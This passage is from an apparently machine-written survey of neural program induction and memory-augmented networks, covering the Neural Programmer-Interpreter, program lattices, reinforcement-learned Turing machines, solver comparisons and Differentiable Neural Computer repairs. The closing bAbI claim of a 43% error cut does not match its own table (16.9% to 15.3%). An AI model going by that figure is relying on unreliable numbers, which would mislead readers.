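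For topological sort, 73 graphs covered every case, and for quicksort a single array of 10 numbers was enough. These sets are small partly because the researchers gave the network only the information it needed. In quicksort, it receives the result of comparing two numbers but not the numbers themselves. The original bubble sort did expose the numbers, which made the list of cases too long to construct easily. The researchers proved the correctness of a version that receives only comparison results, and one array of 10 numbers was enough to check it. An earlier version of quicksort worked just as well in tests, but it was too complicated for them to work out all the cases.

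The Turing-completeness proofs described earlier show that suitable weights exist, whereas Cai and colleagues' proof applies to weights found by training, which is much rarer in this field. But they verified only the network's decisions and assumed that the scratch pad, the pointers and the built-in comparisons work. The proof also requires a finite set of observations, so it does not extend to handwritten digits or recorded speech, which have far too many possible inputs to check.

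A proof also applies to only one set of weights, so training the core on another task can invalidate it. Xiao and colleagues kept the core of a recursive NPI fixed and taught it new programs by training only the library, but its accuracy on the old programs still fell to between 2% and 13%. Reed and de Freitas had avoided such losses by including traces of the old programs in the training data, or by preventing old programs from calling new ones.

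Xiao and colleagues solved the problem by giving the core less to learn. Their core executes only four general templates: a sequence, a condition and two forms of recursion. A specific program fills in a template's blanks with other programs, and a separate classifier checks the condition. At each step, the core chooses among at most nine options instead of the whole library. It learns the four templates from only 11 short traces, and researchers can then verify it once and freeze it. According to Xiao and colleagues, any recursive program can take this form, so the network loses little expressiveness. A core with five LSTM units, compared with 512 in the original, learned 57 such templates perfectly.

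### The objection that someone must already know the algorithm

To produce a trace of bubble sort, a researcher needs a program that performs bubble sort, and that program is faster and more reliable than the network. Kant called full traces a significant hurdle for tasks that nobody knows how to do efficiently. He added that they prevent a network from finding its own shortcuts, which input-output examples at least allow. The correctness proof also depends on an existing program, because it compares the network with one that researchers already trust. Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning*, thought that the need for traces had limited practical interest in the NPI.

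The objection is decisive if the aim is to discover algorithms. The NPI's results are evidence that gradient descent can copy a known algorithm accurately from a few examples, which the earlier machines left in doubt, but not that it can find one. The objection is weaker when whoever makes the traces has information that the trained network will lack. In the car task, the researchers knew the camera's position and could calculate the right movements, while the network had to choose them from images alone. It reached the correct view in about 89% of tests with cars it had not seen in training. People can also demonstrate many tasks they could not program, but a demonstration records only visible actions, and an NPI trace also needs the hierarchy of calls behind them.

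*Neural Program Lattices* (Li, Tarlow and colleagues, 2017) removed most of this second requirement. Its training data consisted mainly of elementary actions in order, such as pointer moves and written digits, without marking where each subprogram began or ended. At every step, its version of the NPI performs an action, calls a program or returns from one. Training maximizes the total probability of all the ways the network could have produced the observed actions. Suppose the probabilities of acting, calling and returning are always 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only one action is possible. The network can produce a single action directly and then return, with a probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. It can also call a subprogram that performs the action and then return twice, with a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.006. The total includes both probabilities and those of all deeper hierarchies.

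The number of possible hierarchies grows exponentially with the length of the sequence, so Li and colleagues grouped them. Two partial executions belong to the same group if they have produced the same number of actions and are at the same depth in the call stack. The probability y of each group follows from the previous step:

y(t+1, l, i) = y(t, l, i−1)·P(act)·P(action i) + y(t, l−1, i)·P(call) + y(t, l+1, i)·P(return)

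Here t is the number of steps, l the depth and i the number of actions produced so far. Each probability on the right-hand side comes from the group that the execution is leaving. For 96 + 125, with 21 actions and three levels of programs, there are at most 66 groups at any step. These groups form the lattice that gives the model its name.

The drawback is that this grouping partly brings back soft operations. Executions in the same group may have different programs on their call stacks, and the lattice stores a weighted average of them. The scratch pad needs no averaging, because executions in a group have all produced the same actions and so left it in the same state. Li and colleagues presented the lattice as a compromise between following every execution separately, which is exact but takes far too much computation, and averaging them all into one state, as the Neural Turing Machine does.

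### How many full traces were still necessary

For addition, Li and colleagues trained the lattice model on 16 examples of each length from 1 to 10 digits. Only 10 of these examples, one per length, were full traces, and the other 150 were plain action sequences. An ordinary NPI trained on only the 10 full traces could not add numbers longer than those in training. The lattice model, trained on all 160 examples, performed about as well as an NPI trained on 160 full traces. It therefore learned most of what it needed from the action sequences, and learned from the few full traces which of many possible hierarchies to use.

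Even with better supervision, Li and colleagues found both models somewhat sensitive to the random seed, so they trained each with 100 seeds. They repeatedly drew 25 of the trained models, chose the one that did best on a separate set of 10-digit sums, and averaged the results of the chosen models. Their published accuracy is therefore for the best of 25 runs, and a single run could do worse.

In *Parametrized Hierarchical Procedures for Neural Programming*, Fox, Shin and colleagues (2018) reduced the number of full traces to three by simplifying the model. They replaced the LSTM's hidden state with a program counter, which records only how many steps the current program has taken. The model cannot use recursion or pass arguments, but it has so few possible states that training can compute exact gradients without averaging call stacks.

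| Model | Full traces out of 160 | 500-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPI | 160 | Below 100% | Below 100% |
| Neural Program Lattice | 10 | 100% | Below 100% |
| Program-counter model | 3 | 100% | 100% |

Fox and colleagues also used a task from Li and colleagues in which an agent builds a rectangle of blocks on a grid. With 64 full traces, the program-counter model succeeded in every test and the NPI in 72.4%. Both models have exact gradients when every trace is complete, so exact gradients cannot explain this difference. The program-counter model is simpler and was probably easier to train, although the two studies also used different batch sizes. With 16 full traces and 48 action sequences, the program-counter model succeeded in 96.9% of tests and the lattice in 50.2%.

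For the result with three traces, as for any with fewer than 10 full traces, Fox and colleagues had to stop training the top-level program early, and they chose among saved versions of the model. They also found that action sequences improved performance only when the full traces already gave decent results, because too many action sequences could pull the model towards a different hierarchy. Rampersad and Kushman, in the poster *NPL*, gave another reason the lattice needed full traces. Its loss provides a gradient only once the model has some chance of producing the entire action sequence, and an untrained model has practically none.

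Training on action sequences only partly resolves the objection, because someone still has to carry out the algorithm step by step, even though nobody has to annotate the subprograms. For addition, the pointer moves and written digits reveal most of the algorithm. Pierrot and colleagues later replaced demonstrations with reinforcement learning and a test of whether each program had succeeded, but a person still had to specify the list of programs and their hierarchy.

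## Reinforcement learning and program solvers in place of soft execution, 2015–2020

The Neural Programmer-Interpreter could make hard choices because its training traces included the correct ones. Without traces, hard choices cannot be trained by backpropagation because they provide no gradient, although they are exact and take little computation. Soft operations provide a gradient, but they blur the data and access every memory cell at every step. Some researchers kept the hard choices and trained them by reinforcement learning, in which a network tries actions and comes to favour those that earn a reward. Others used constraint solvers, which search for a program by logical deduction instead of gradients.

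### Learning where to move by trial and error

Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, gave a controller an input tape, a memory tape and an output tape. At each step, the input and memory heads can move one cell in either direction or stay put, and the output head can write a symbol and advance or wait. This gives 18 combinations of moves per step and about 3.6 trillion possible sequences over ten steps. The controller learns what to write through backpropagation, because symbols and memory contents are still outputs with a gradient. It learns where to move the heads through REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method.

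The aim is to maximise the expected reward

J = Σ_a p(a)·R(a)

where a is a whole sequence of moves, p(a) is the probability that the controller makes them, and R(a) is the total log-probability it then gives to the correct output symbols. The sum has far too many terms to compute. But the gradient of p(a) equals p(a) times the gradient of log p(a), so the part of the gradient that concerns the moves is itself an average over sequences:

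∇J = average of R(a)·Σ_t ∇log p(a_t | earlier moves)

The controller can estimate this average by running the machine a few times. The reward from each run raises or lowers the probability of the moves made in that run, and no gradient has to pass through the moves themselves.

The gradient estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose the controller moves left or right with equal probability, and the reward is −9 for right and −10 for left. If a single number θ sets the probability of moving right through a sigmoid, a run that moves right gives a gradient of −4.5 and a run that moves left gives +5. The average is 0.25, which correctly favours moving right, but each run that moves right makes that move less likely. The random error in the average falls to the size of the true gradient only after about 360 runs.

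Zaremba and Sutskever used three measures against this noise and described all three as crucial. They credited each move only with rewards that came after it, since a move cannot affect earlier rewards. They also subtracted a baseline, an estimate of the reward expected at that step, which leaves the average gradient unchanged. In the example, a baseline of −9.5 makes both runs give exactly 0.25. The third measure was a second LSTM that read the whole input tape and then predicted the baseline for each problem, so that the controller was not penalised for drawing a hard one.

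They also wrote a test that goes through every possible sequence of moves on a tiny problem and compares the resulting gradient with one calculated numerically. The test revealed errors in their early implementations. Such errors can easily be mistaken for bad luck in training because the estimator is so noisy.

The machine learned to copy a sequence and to remove duplicates from one in which every symbol appeared three times. With an LSTM controller, it failed to reverse a sequence or to copy it two or three times, although an LSTM should in principle be powerful enough for both. It learned these tasks once the controller had a direct path for copying an input symbol to the memory or the output. This path suits tasks that rearrange symbols but would not help with many others. Even with it, the machine could not learn long addition in base 3, or repeated copying when the input head could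 move only forward. It sorted reasonably well, but with an improvised method that relied heavily on the controller's hidden state.

Without a curriculum, training worked only on very short sequences. The machine either learned a task in fewer than 20,000 updates or never solved it. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with discrete interfaces to learn the Dyck Language* (2021) reports the same pattern for a task based on correctly nested brackets. Zaremba and Sutskever called the machine Turing-complete because it can postpone its output and has an unlimited tape, but added that "it is not very powerful because it is very difficult to train".

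### Controllers that remember too much

Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples*, used Q-learning on a simpler machine with no memory tape. Its controller moves a head over an input tape or a grid of digits and writes the answer on an output tape. It learns a function Q(s, a) that estimates the total future reward after taking action a in state s, and normally takes the action with the highest value. Each correct digit earns a reward of 1, and the first mistake ends the attempt.

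Standard Q-learning failed on most of the tasks, so the researchers changed it in three ways. They divided Q by the number of digits left, because a correct move would otherwise be worth 100 when 100 digits remain but only 3 when three remain. They updated Q from the rewards the controller collected over a run of steps, about 20 on average, instead of relying on its unreliable estimate after one step. They also added a penalty that lowered the values of wrong actions. The table gives the share of ten seeds that solved 50 test problems without error.

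| Task | Controller | Standard, 100 digits | With all changes, 100 digits | With all changes, 1,000 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | GRU | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse | GRU | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse | Feedforward | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Follow arrows on a grid | GRU | 0% | 90% | 80% |
| Follow arrows on a grid | Feedforward | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Add two numbers | GRU | 70% | 100% | 100% |
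| Add three numbers, special curriculum | GRU | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Multiply by one digit | GRU | 0% | 100% | 0% |

No run learned to add three numbers without the special curriculum, which began with sums that had no carries and many zeros. Training on two-number addition took a median of 21 minutes in base 10 and 250 minutes in base 2. Binary took longer because a controller that reads the wrong digits still writes the correct one about half the time, so the reward often reinforces bad moves.

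Zaremba and colleagues also trained controllers that received the correct moves, to test whether the search for moves was the main obstacle. These controllers still failed on longer inputs. To reverse a sequence, a controller should move right until it reaches an end marker and then turn back. LSTM controllers trained on sequences of up to ten symbols instead learned to turn back after at most ten steps, and their choice of moves became uncertain on longer sequences. A feedforward controller has no hidden state in which to count steps, so it has to use the marker. Without hidden state it also cannot store a carry, so it failed at addition.

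The harm from extra capacity is even clearer on the copying task, where raising the number of GRU units from 200 to 600 with standard Q-learning cut the success rate from 90% to 30%. The larger controller can represent everything the smaller one can, but it can also represent more rules that work only at the training lengths.

Li, Gimeno and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Generalization and Efficiency in Neural Programs*, went further and removed the controller's hidden state. For sorting, their controller has four index variables that point into the list. It receives comparisons of the elements at these positions with one another and with their neighbours, but not the whole list or its length. Its instructions move an index, swap two elements, or call a function and return from it, while the environment keeps the call stack. An earlier version that received comparisons of every pair of elements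 sorted all lists of 10 to 20 elements, the lengths used in training, but only 33% of lists of 30 and none of 40. With the restricted input, the controller sorted every test list of up to 1,000 elements.

Its training combined reinforcement learning with imitation. Each step incurred a small penalty, and a weak extra term in the loss favoured the move that quicksort would make. After training on lists of 30 to 50 elements, the best controller correctly sorted lists of 100,000 in 4.2 million steps on average, compared with 4.6 million for quicksort. With the same instructions but without imitation, reinforcement learning still produced a correct sorting method, but it took about 502,000 steps on lists of 1,000, 18 times as many as quicksort.

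These results depend heavily on the interface, which Li, Gimeno and colleagues based on known algorithms. The environment also decides when the list is sorted, so the controller never has to learn when to stop. A step that runs a neural network takes more computation than an ordinary instruction, so a program with fewer steps is not necessarily faster. Because the controller no longer copies its teacher, the researchers could not prove it correct, whereas Cai and colleagues had proved the recursive Neural Programmer-Interpreter correct. In a second task, searching a sorted list, the learned method took 7.0 steps on lists of 50, against 9.2 for binary search. Its answers generalised to lists of 1,000, but it took 86 steps, against 22 for binary search.

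### Soft and hard addresses in the same machine

Unlike these studies, *Dynamic Neural Turing Machine with Continuous and Discrete Addressing Schemes* (Gulcehre, Chandar and colleagues, 2016) also trained a soft version of its own machine for comparison. In this variant of the Neural Turing Machine, each memory cell has a trained address vector alongside its changeable content, so the controller can learn its own way of moving between locations. The continuous version uses soft addresses. During training, the discrete version samples one cell with probabilities given by the address weights and learns through REINFORCE. After training, it always picks the cell with the largest weight.

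They tested both on bAbI, a set of 20 types of questions about very short stories. The result depended on the controller:

| Controller and addressing | Average error |
|---|---|
| GRU, continuous | 24.2% |
| GRU, discrete | 21.8% |
| Feedforward, continuous | 12.8% |
| Feedforward, discrete | 68.3% |
| Feedforward, gradual change from continuous to discrete | 37.8% |
| Feedforward, trained as continuous, discretised for the test | 57.2% |

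With a GRU, discrete addressing did slightly better, by 2.4 points overall. Gulcehre and colleagues attributed this to questions that require retrieving one stored fact exactly, such as those about lists, where the error fell from 11.0% to 0.7%. The overall gain could be due to chance, since Graves and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.9 points between runs of a Neural Turing Machine on the same questions, in a somewhat different setup.

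The gap with a feedforward controller is far too large for that explanation. A GRU can keep some facts in its hidden state and learn from them while its heads are still reading the wrong cells, but a feedforward controller has only the external memory, so it learns almost nothing until the heads work. Starting with soft addresses and slowly changing to hard ones recovered part of the lost performance. Discretising a soft model after training made it much worse, as it had with the Neural Random-Access Machine.

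All these machines did much worse than memory networks, which store each sentence unchanged and learn only how to read. One of these, the End-To-End Memory Network, had an error of 4.2%. Gulcehre and colleagues considered the Neural Turing Machine more expressive because it can rewrite its memory, and attributed its higher error to the difficulty of learning what to write.

### Gradient descent against constraint solvers

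A failed training run does not show whether the problem was hard or the search method was poor. *TerpreT* (Gaunt, Kushman and colleagues, 2016) addressed this by giving the same problems to different search methods. TerpreT is a language in which a user describes an unknown program as a list of blanks, each with a few permitted values, and writes an interpreter that specifies how the completed program runs. The system can use that one description to search for the program by gradient descent or with any of three solvers.

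For gradient descent, each blank holds a probability distribution, and the interpreter runs softly, as in the Neural Random-Access Machine. The trained parameters represent the program text directly, so there is no neural controller, and discretising them gives readable source code. A constraint solver instead treats every example as a set of conditions that the blanks must satisfy. It can tentatively fill some blanks, derive the consequences, and, if it reaches a contradiction, rule out many other programs at once.

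The researchers used 12 tasks with 5 to 16 examples each. They ran gradient descent from 20 random starts for each of up to 120 combinations of training settings. The solvers had one attempt of up to four hours.

| Program type and task | Gradient descent, best settings | Gradient descent, all settings | Z3 solver | Sketch solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing machine: invert bits | 100% | 51% | 0.7 s | 3.1 s |
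| Turing machine: prepend a zero | 100% | 37% | 0.9 s | 2.6 s |
| Turing machine: subtract 1 | 25% | 2% | 1.6 s | 3.3 s |
| Circuit: shift register | 0% | 0% | 0.7 s | 2.7 s |
| Circuit: full adder | 0% | 0% | 1.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Circuit: two-bit adder | 0% | 0% | 174 s | 355 s |
| Basic blocks: read an array element | 50% | 1.1% | 14 s | 4.3 s |
| Basic blocks: subtract 1 | 5% | 0.04% | Failed | 559 s |
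| Basic blocks: item k of a list | 0% | 0% | Failed | 5,493 s |
| Assembly: read an array element | 90% | 16% | 11 s | 3.8 s |
| Assembly: subtract 1 | 0% | 0% | Failed | 69 s |
| Assembly: item k of a list | 0% | 0% | Failed | 17 s |

Sketch solved all 12 tasks, while Z3 and a solver based on integer linear programming each solved eight. Gradient descent solved six, one of them in a single run out of 2,400. Each run took between 77 and 812 seconds on the tasks it could solve, so gradient descent was not competitive even with a 100% success rate. Given five examples, none of the solvers could find a program for merging two sorted lists, even in 40 hours.

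Basic blocks and assembly code can express the same programs, so expressiveness does not explain the differences between them. Basic blocks may branch after every instruction, while assembly code favours straight sequences. Sketch found the list program more than 300 times faster in assembly code than in basic blocks, so the form of the language affects solvers as well as gradient descent.

Gradient descent had one unusual advantage over the solvers, which was that it benefited from having more parts than it needed. When Gaunt and colleagues had it build a NAND gate from two gates, the minimum, it succeeded from 36% of starting points. Adding an unnecessary third gate raised this to 60%. Spare gates and wires also helped it find the full adder, but they slowed the solvers down, mostly by adding possibilities to rule out. For gradient descent, extra parts create more correct solutions and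 more ways out of a bad position, which fits the better reliability of larger Neural GPUs.

Kurach and colleagues had trained their machine to find item k of a list, but gradient descent failed at this task in Gaunt and colleagues' experiments. Gaunt and colleagues suggested two possible reasons for the difference but did not test them. Kurach and colleagues' machine runs all its modules at every step, which may let it develop several partial solutions in parallel. Its neural controller is also freer to choose a different operation at each step, and may steer the search towards circuits that repeat.

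### The parity chain

Gaunt and colleagues built a problem that a person can solve at a glance to show how soft execution misleads gradient descent. A ring contains K unknown bits, and the only constraints are that the first bit is 0 and that the sum of every two neighbours is even. Neighbouring bits must therefore be equal, so all the bits are 0.

Soft execution gives each bit a probability m_i of being 1. The probability that two neighbours agree is then

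P(agree) = m_i·m_(i+1) + (1 − m_i)·(1 − m_(i+1))

and the loss is the sum of −log P(agree) around the ring. Suppose that random starting values have led one bit to 0 and the next but one to 1. The bit between them, with probability m, agrees with the first with probability 1 − m and with the second with probability m. Its part of the loss is −log(1 − m) − log m, which is lowest at m = ½. One neighbour pulls it towards 0 and the other pulls equally hard towards 1, so the gradient is zero and the bit stays undecided.

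This could not happen in an exact calculation. The middle bit disagrees with one of its neighbours whether it is 0 or 1, so the probability that both conditions hold is zero. Soft execution calculates that probability as ½ × ½ = ¼ because it treats the bit's two appearances as independent. The same approximation let a register in the Neural Random-Access Machine appear unequal to itself.

In a ring of eight, the probabilities 0, ½, 1, 1, 1, ½, 0, 0 form an island of ones with undecided bits at its edges. The loss is 4·log 2, or 2.77, compared with 0 for the correct answer, yet the gradient is zero everywhere. Nor can the island easily shrink, because shifting an edge by one place first raises the loss. Gaunt and colleagues proved that a ring of K bits has at least 2^((K−1)/2) such traps, or about 10^19 for K = 128. They then measured how often training reached the correct answer:

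| Ring size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 100% | 53% | 14% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| With noise and other aids, best of 100 settings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70% | 80% | 0% |
| With noise and other aids, all settings | 84% | 42% | 21% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

The 80% at K = 64 came from one unusual combination of settings under which the starting values hardly mattered. The training aids were mostly those used on the Neural Random-Access Machine, including gradient noise and an entropy bonus, and they only raised the ring size at which training failed. A solver avoids this difficulty by deducing each bit from the one before. The first bit is 0, so the second must be 0, and so on around the ring.

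### Language features that help gradient descent

Feser, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2016), in *Differentiable Functional Program Interpreters*, kept gradient descent but redesigned the language in which it searched for programs. They started from an assembly language with jumps and added features from functional programming, a style in which programs combine functions and do not overwrite data. They ran each task 300 times, with five training examples per run. A run succeeded only if the discretised program was correct on those five examples and on 25 new ones.

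| Version of the language | Length of a list | Reverse a list | Sum of a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly with jumps | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plus fixed memory allocation | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Plus a built-in loop | 16% | 86% | 33% |
| Combinators in place of the loop | 44% | 41% | 31% |
| Combinators and types | 75% | 33% | 41% |
| Combinators and unchangeable registers | 100% | 46% | 88% |
| Combinators, types and unchangeable registers | 100% | 48% | 92% |

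Training had some success with built-in loops and none without them. With jumps, the model has to learn which line comes next, and a soft instruction pointer spread over several lines mixes the effects of many executions. A built-in loop removes this uncertainty because each time step corresponds to exactly one line. Combinators are ready-made loops for common operations, such as applying a function to every element or accumulating a total. They helped with finding the length but not with reversing, where the simpler loop worked best.

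Fixed memory allocation also prevents blur. Suppose each of two instructions has a 50% chance of storing a new item in the next free cell. The pointer to the next free cell is then spread over three positions with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and the two items partly overlap. Giving every time step its own cell, used or not, prevents this overlap. Fixed allocation made no difference to the results in the table, where the jumps prevented any success, but it clearly helped on programs without loops. Immutable registers, which also give each instruction its own place for its result, stopped poor starting programs from overwriting their inputs.

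The type system keeps numbers, pointers and true-or-false values in separate storage, so a program cannot add 1 to a pointer by mistake. Adding a penalty for such errors to the loss instead had no effect. Types mattered most when there were more programs to search. In a second experiment, Feser and colleagues allowed longer programs, which raised the number of possible programs from about 10^7 to 10^20. With combinators and types, 96% of runs still found the length of a list, compared with fewer than 1% with combinators and unchangeable registers.

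Most of these features make the language less expressive. A template with one loop over a list rules out many programs that jumps could produce, and separate storage rules out every program that mixes types. Most of the excluded programs were useless, but not all. Finding the second-to-last element worked in 23% of runs with the simple loop and mutable registers, but in none with the full set of features.

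Writing the program as source code also reduced the number of examples needed. Almost every program that fitted the five training examples also passed the test. A simplified Neural Random-Access Machine, trained to find the length of a list, never succeeded with fewer than 50 examples unless the researchers removed every module that the ideal solution did not need.

The redesigned language still performed worse than a solver. On 13 list tasks, the λ² program synthesiser solved ten, often within milliseconds. The full differentiable language also solved ten at least once, but it solved four of these in no more than 3% of runs. λ² failed to solve the other three tasks within ten minutes. At least one version of the differentiable language solved each of them, but for two the success rates were 1% or less.

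### Noisy examples and images

All these comparisons used short programs and error-free examples, which suit a solver. A solver normally has to find a program that fits every example exactly, so one wrong answer among five can leave it with no program or a wrong one. Gradient descent can tolerate a small loss on a bad example and process a large dataset a few examples at a time. Gaunt and colleagues noted, however, that Z3 and Sketch can also search for the best program instead of one that fits every example.

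Images are harder for these solvers. A program that adds two handwritten digits needs a neural network to recognise them, and the solvers were not designed to search over the thousands of real-valued weights in such a network. With a differentiable interpreter, the error in the final sum can train the network and the program together. *Differentiable Programs with Neural Libraries* (2016) presents systems of this kind, in which programs call trainable networks as subroutines and later tasks reuse networks from earlier ones.

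This is a good reason to keep differentiable interpreters, but the comparisons with solvers do not test it, because neither Gaunt and colleagues nor Feser and colleagues included noisy or perceptual data, where both groups expected gradient-based methods to be most useful. Making a program differentiable also does not remove the traps found in the parity chain, because the program's structure is still a set of discrete choices. *HOUDINI* (2018) therefore uses a symbolic search, guided by types, to propose the program's structure, and uses gradient descent only to train the neural networks inside it.

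## Repairing and simplifying memory networks, 2015–2026

Some researchers avoided soft memory by using constraint solvers or hard choices. Others kept the soft memory of the Neural Turing Machine and tried to find out why training the machine so often failed. Their repairs included both adding parts and removing them.

### Smoothing the memory and choosing its starting contents

Zhang and colleagues noticed that the Neural Turing Machine usually converged with a small memory table but struggled with a large one, where the test error sometimes jumped sharply. They suspected that individual writes pushed the contents of the table too far from what the controller expected. To smooth these changes, they added a second table, M_h, which accumulates the contents of the first, M_c:

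M_h(t) = a·M_h(t−1) + b·M_c(t)

The controller writes to the first table but reads from the second. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, for example, a bad write that lasts for one step enters the second table at a tenth of its strength. Another version gives the second table its own write head, and a third connects each layer of a multi-layer controller to a separate table.

Zhang and colleagues ran each version at least five times and showed the most common outcome. The first two versions had far fewer jumps in error than the original. The original converged about 500 updates sooner on copying, but it rarely converged on associative recall. When it did, it needed about 50,000 updates, compared with 37,000 for the version with a second write head. The multi-layer version was no more stable than the original, so adding memory alone did not improve stability.

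The starting contents of the table also matter, and the 2014 paper did not specify them. Of the seven public implementations that Collier and Beel examined, five filled the table with random numbers, one learned the starting values during training, and one set every entry to the same small constant. Collier and Beel compared the three schemes with ten runs each, using 10^−6 as the constant:

| Task | Speed-up of constant over learned values | Speed-up of constant over random values |
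|---|---|---|
| Copy | 3.5 times | Random values failed in the time allowed |
| Repeat copy | 1.43 times | 1.35 times |
| Associative recall | 1.15 times | 5.3 times |

The constant scheme was on average about twice as fast as the next best, probably because a nearly empty cell adds almost nothing to a blurred read, whereas random numbers add noise until the controller erases them. The speeds are based on the median error of the ten runs, so they do not show how many runs succeeded.

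Collier and Beel had no trouble with the NaN gradients that had stopped training in some public versions. They limited the controller's outputs to between −20 and 20, which keeps the sharpening exponent at or below 21. For an address spread evenly over their 128 cells, this limit is just low enough to keep the weights from rounding to zero, but it would be too high for 256 cells.

### Sparse Access Memory: reading four cells instead of all of them

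Training with a large table also takes a lot of computation and storage. Soft reads and writes involve every cell, and backpropagation needs the table's contents at every step, so a simple implementation stores a copy of the table for each step. Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016) report in *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes* that training a Neural Turing Machine on a sequence of 100 steps takes about 30 megabytes with 64 cells but 29 gigabytes with 64,000.

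Their Sparse Access Memory reads only the few cells most similar to the key, usually four, and gives all the others a weight of zero. An index of similar vectors finds these cells without searching the whole table. The machine writes either to the cells it has just read or to the one it has left unused for longest:

w_write(t) = α·(γ·w_read(t−1) + (1 − γ)·I(t))

I(t) puts all its weight on the least recently used cell, γ balances the two options, and α sets the write strength. Each write changes only a few cells, so the software can record the changes and undo them one at a time during backpropagation. With a million cells, a forward and backward pass took 7 milliseconds, compared with 12 seconds for the Neural Turing Machine.

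Cells that the machine does not read receive no gradient, so training no longer provides information about what reading them would have done. This did little harm when Rae and colleagues used 30 seeds to compare the sparse machine with the Neural Turing Machine and with a soft version of their own design. The sparse machine learned copying about as quickly as the soft ones and learned associative recall and priority sort faster, even though the researchers had chosen the learning rate that suited their soft version. It may have learned faster because cells with zero weight cannot blur a read or lose data to a stray write.

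The savings also made much longer training sequences possible. Rae and colleagues used a curriculum that doubled the maximum length whenever the error fell below a threshold, because raising it by a fixed amount each time would have taken too long. On associative recall, a model trained on sequences of up to 10,000 steps still did much better than chance on sequences of 200,000.

### The Differentiable Neural Computer: finding free cells and remembering their order

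Graves and colleagues designed the Differentiable Neural Computer to overcome two weaknesses of the Neural Turing Machine, which cannot free used cells and can lose the order of its writes. The new model keeps content lookup but replaces shifts with two new mechanisms. *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016) describes how it answered questions about family trees and a map of the London Underground.

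The first is memory allocation, which relies on a usage value u between 0 and 1 for each cell. After a write with weight w, the usage becomes

u_new = (u + w − u·w)·ψ

where ψ is the product of (1 − f·w_read) over all the read heads. The free gate f is a controller output that determines whether a read releases the cell. A full write to an empty cell raises its usage to 1. If a head then reads the cell with full weight and f = 0.9, the usage falls to 0.1.

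To find space for new data, the machine ranks the cells from least to most used. Each cell's weight is 1 minus its usage, multiplied by the usage of every cell ranked before it. If three cells have usages of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, their weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0.005, so nearly all of a new write goes to the least used cell. The controller can also update an existing cell through content lookup.

The second mechanism is a table of temporal links. The entry L(i, j) is close to 1 if the machine wrote to cell i immediately after cell j. At each write, the table changes as follows:

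L_new(i, j) = (1 − w(i) − w(j))·L(i, j) + w(i)·p(j)

where p(j) shows how far cell j was the last one written. If the machine writes to cell 5 and then to cell 2, L(2, 5) becomes 1. Multiplying a read address by L moves the head from cell 5 to cell 2, and multiplying by the transpose of L moves it back. A sequence therefore no longer has to occupy adjacent cells. At each step, a read head mixes three addresses: one from content lookup, one from following the links forwards and one from following them backwards.

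On the 2014 tasks, these additions made little difference to learning speed. Collier and Beel found that the Differentiable Neural Computer learned copying 1.2 times as fast as their Neural Turing Machine, repeat copy 1.06 times as fast and associative recall at the same speed. The gap was much larger on the bAbI story questions, for which Rae and colleagues trained each model 15 times:

| Model | Error of the best run | Mean error and standard deviation |
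|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 28.0% | 28.7% ± 0.5 |
| Neural Turing Machine | 17.5% | 26.6% ± 3.7 |
| Sparse Access Memory | 4.1% | 11.5% ± 5.9 |
| Soft version of Sparse Access Memory | 3.3% | 8.7% ± 6.4 |
| Differentiable Neural Computer | 5.2% | 12.8% ± 4.7 |
| Sparse Differentiable Neural Computer | 2.9% | 6.4% ± 2.5 |

On average, the Neural Turing Machine barely beat an LSTM, although its best run was much better. Rae and colleagues suggested that it did poorly because it cannot allocate memory effectively. The table supports this, since all four models that direct new writes to unused cells had less than half its mean error. Two of the four have no temporal links, so the links cannot account for most of the improvement.

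The sparse version of the Differentiable Neural Computer was simpler than the full version but had half the mean error. It stored at most eight links per cell, used the simpler writing rule of Sparse Access Memory, and passed no gradients through the links. With 2,048 cells, it was about 440 times as fast as the full version, whose link table has more than four million entries at that size.

### Three faults and their repairs

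Csordás and Schmidhuber examined the internal signals of trained Differentiable Neural Computers and found three faults. The first is that content lookup compares the key with the whole cell, including the data to be retrieved. Suppose a controller marks the start of a sequence by writing a 1 in one of a cell's 16 entries, and the other 15 entries hold data of size 1. A key that specifies only the mark has a similarity of just 0.25 with the right cell. If memory has 15 other cells, each with a similarity of 0, a key strength of 10 gives the right cell 45% of the weight.

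Csordás and Schmidhuber let the controller produce a mask, a list of numbers that multiplies both the key and every cell before they are compared. Masking the data entries gives the right cell more than 99% of the weight in this example. A mask value near 0 also blocks the gradient, so they kept every value above 0.1. Training was slower without this limit.

The second fault is that releasing a cell lowers its usage but leaves its contents in place. If the controller marks the start of each new sequence in the same way, a later search finds both the old and new marks and cannot distinguish them. The repair multiplies each cell's contents by ψ, the same factor that lowers its usage, so releasing a cell also erases it.

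The third fault is that the temporal links blur. Every write weakens the links of all the cells it touches. If 50 later writes each put a stray weight of 0.01 on both of two linked cells, the link between them keeps only 36% of its strength. The blur compounds when the network follows several links in a row. If each move sends 90% of the weight to the correct cell, only about 35% is still on the right path after ten moves. Csordás and Schmidhuber therefore reused the Neural Turing Machine's sharpening step, applying it to the addresses that the links produce.

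The researchers tested the repairs on a version of repeat copy with up to 14 sequences of up to eight vectors each and only 16 memory cells, which forces the machine to reuse its memory. The original Differentiable Neural Computer could not solve this task, but the repaired one made no errors. The recordings also showed that without sharpening, the controller relied on content lookup and barely used the links, even though they were designed for this kind of task. With sharpening, it used the links for every sequence.

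On bAbI, the best combination of repairs cut the mean error by 43% from the 16.7% that Graves and colleagues had reported:

| Version | Mean error and standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Original, retrained | 16.9% ± 5.2 |
| Erasure and sharpening | 15.3% ± 3.5 |
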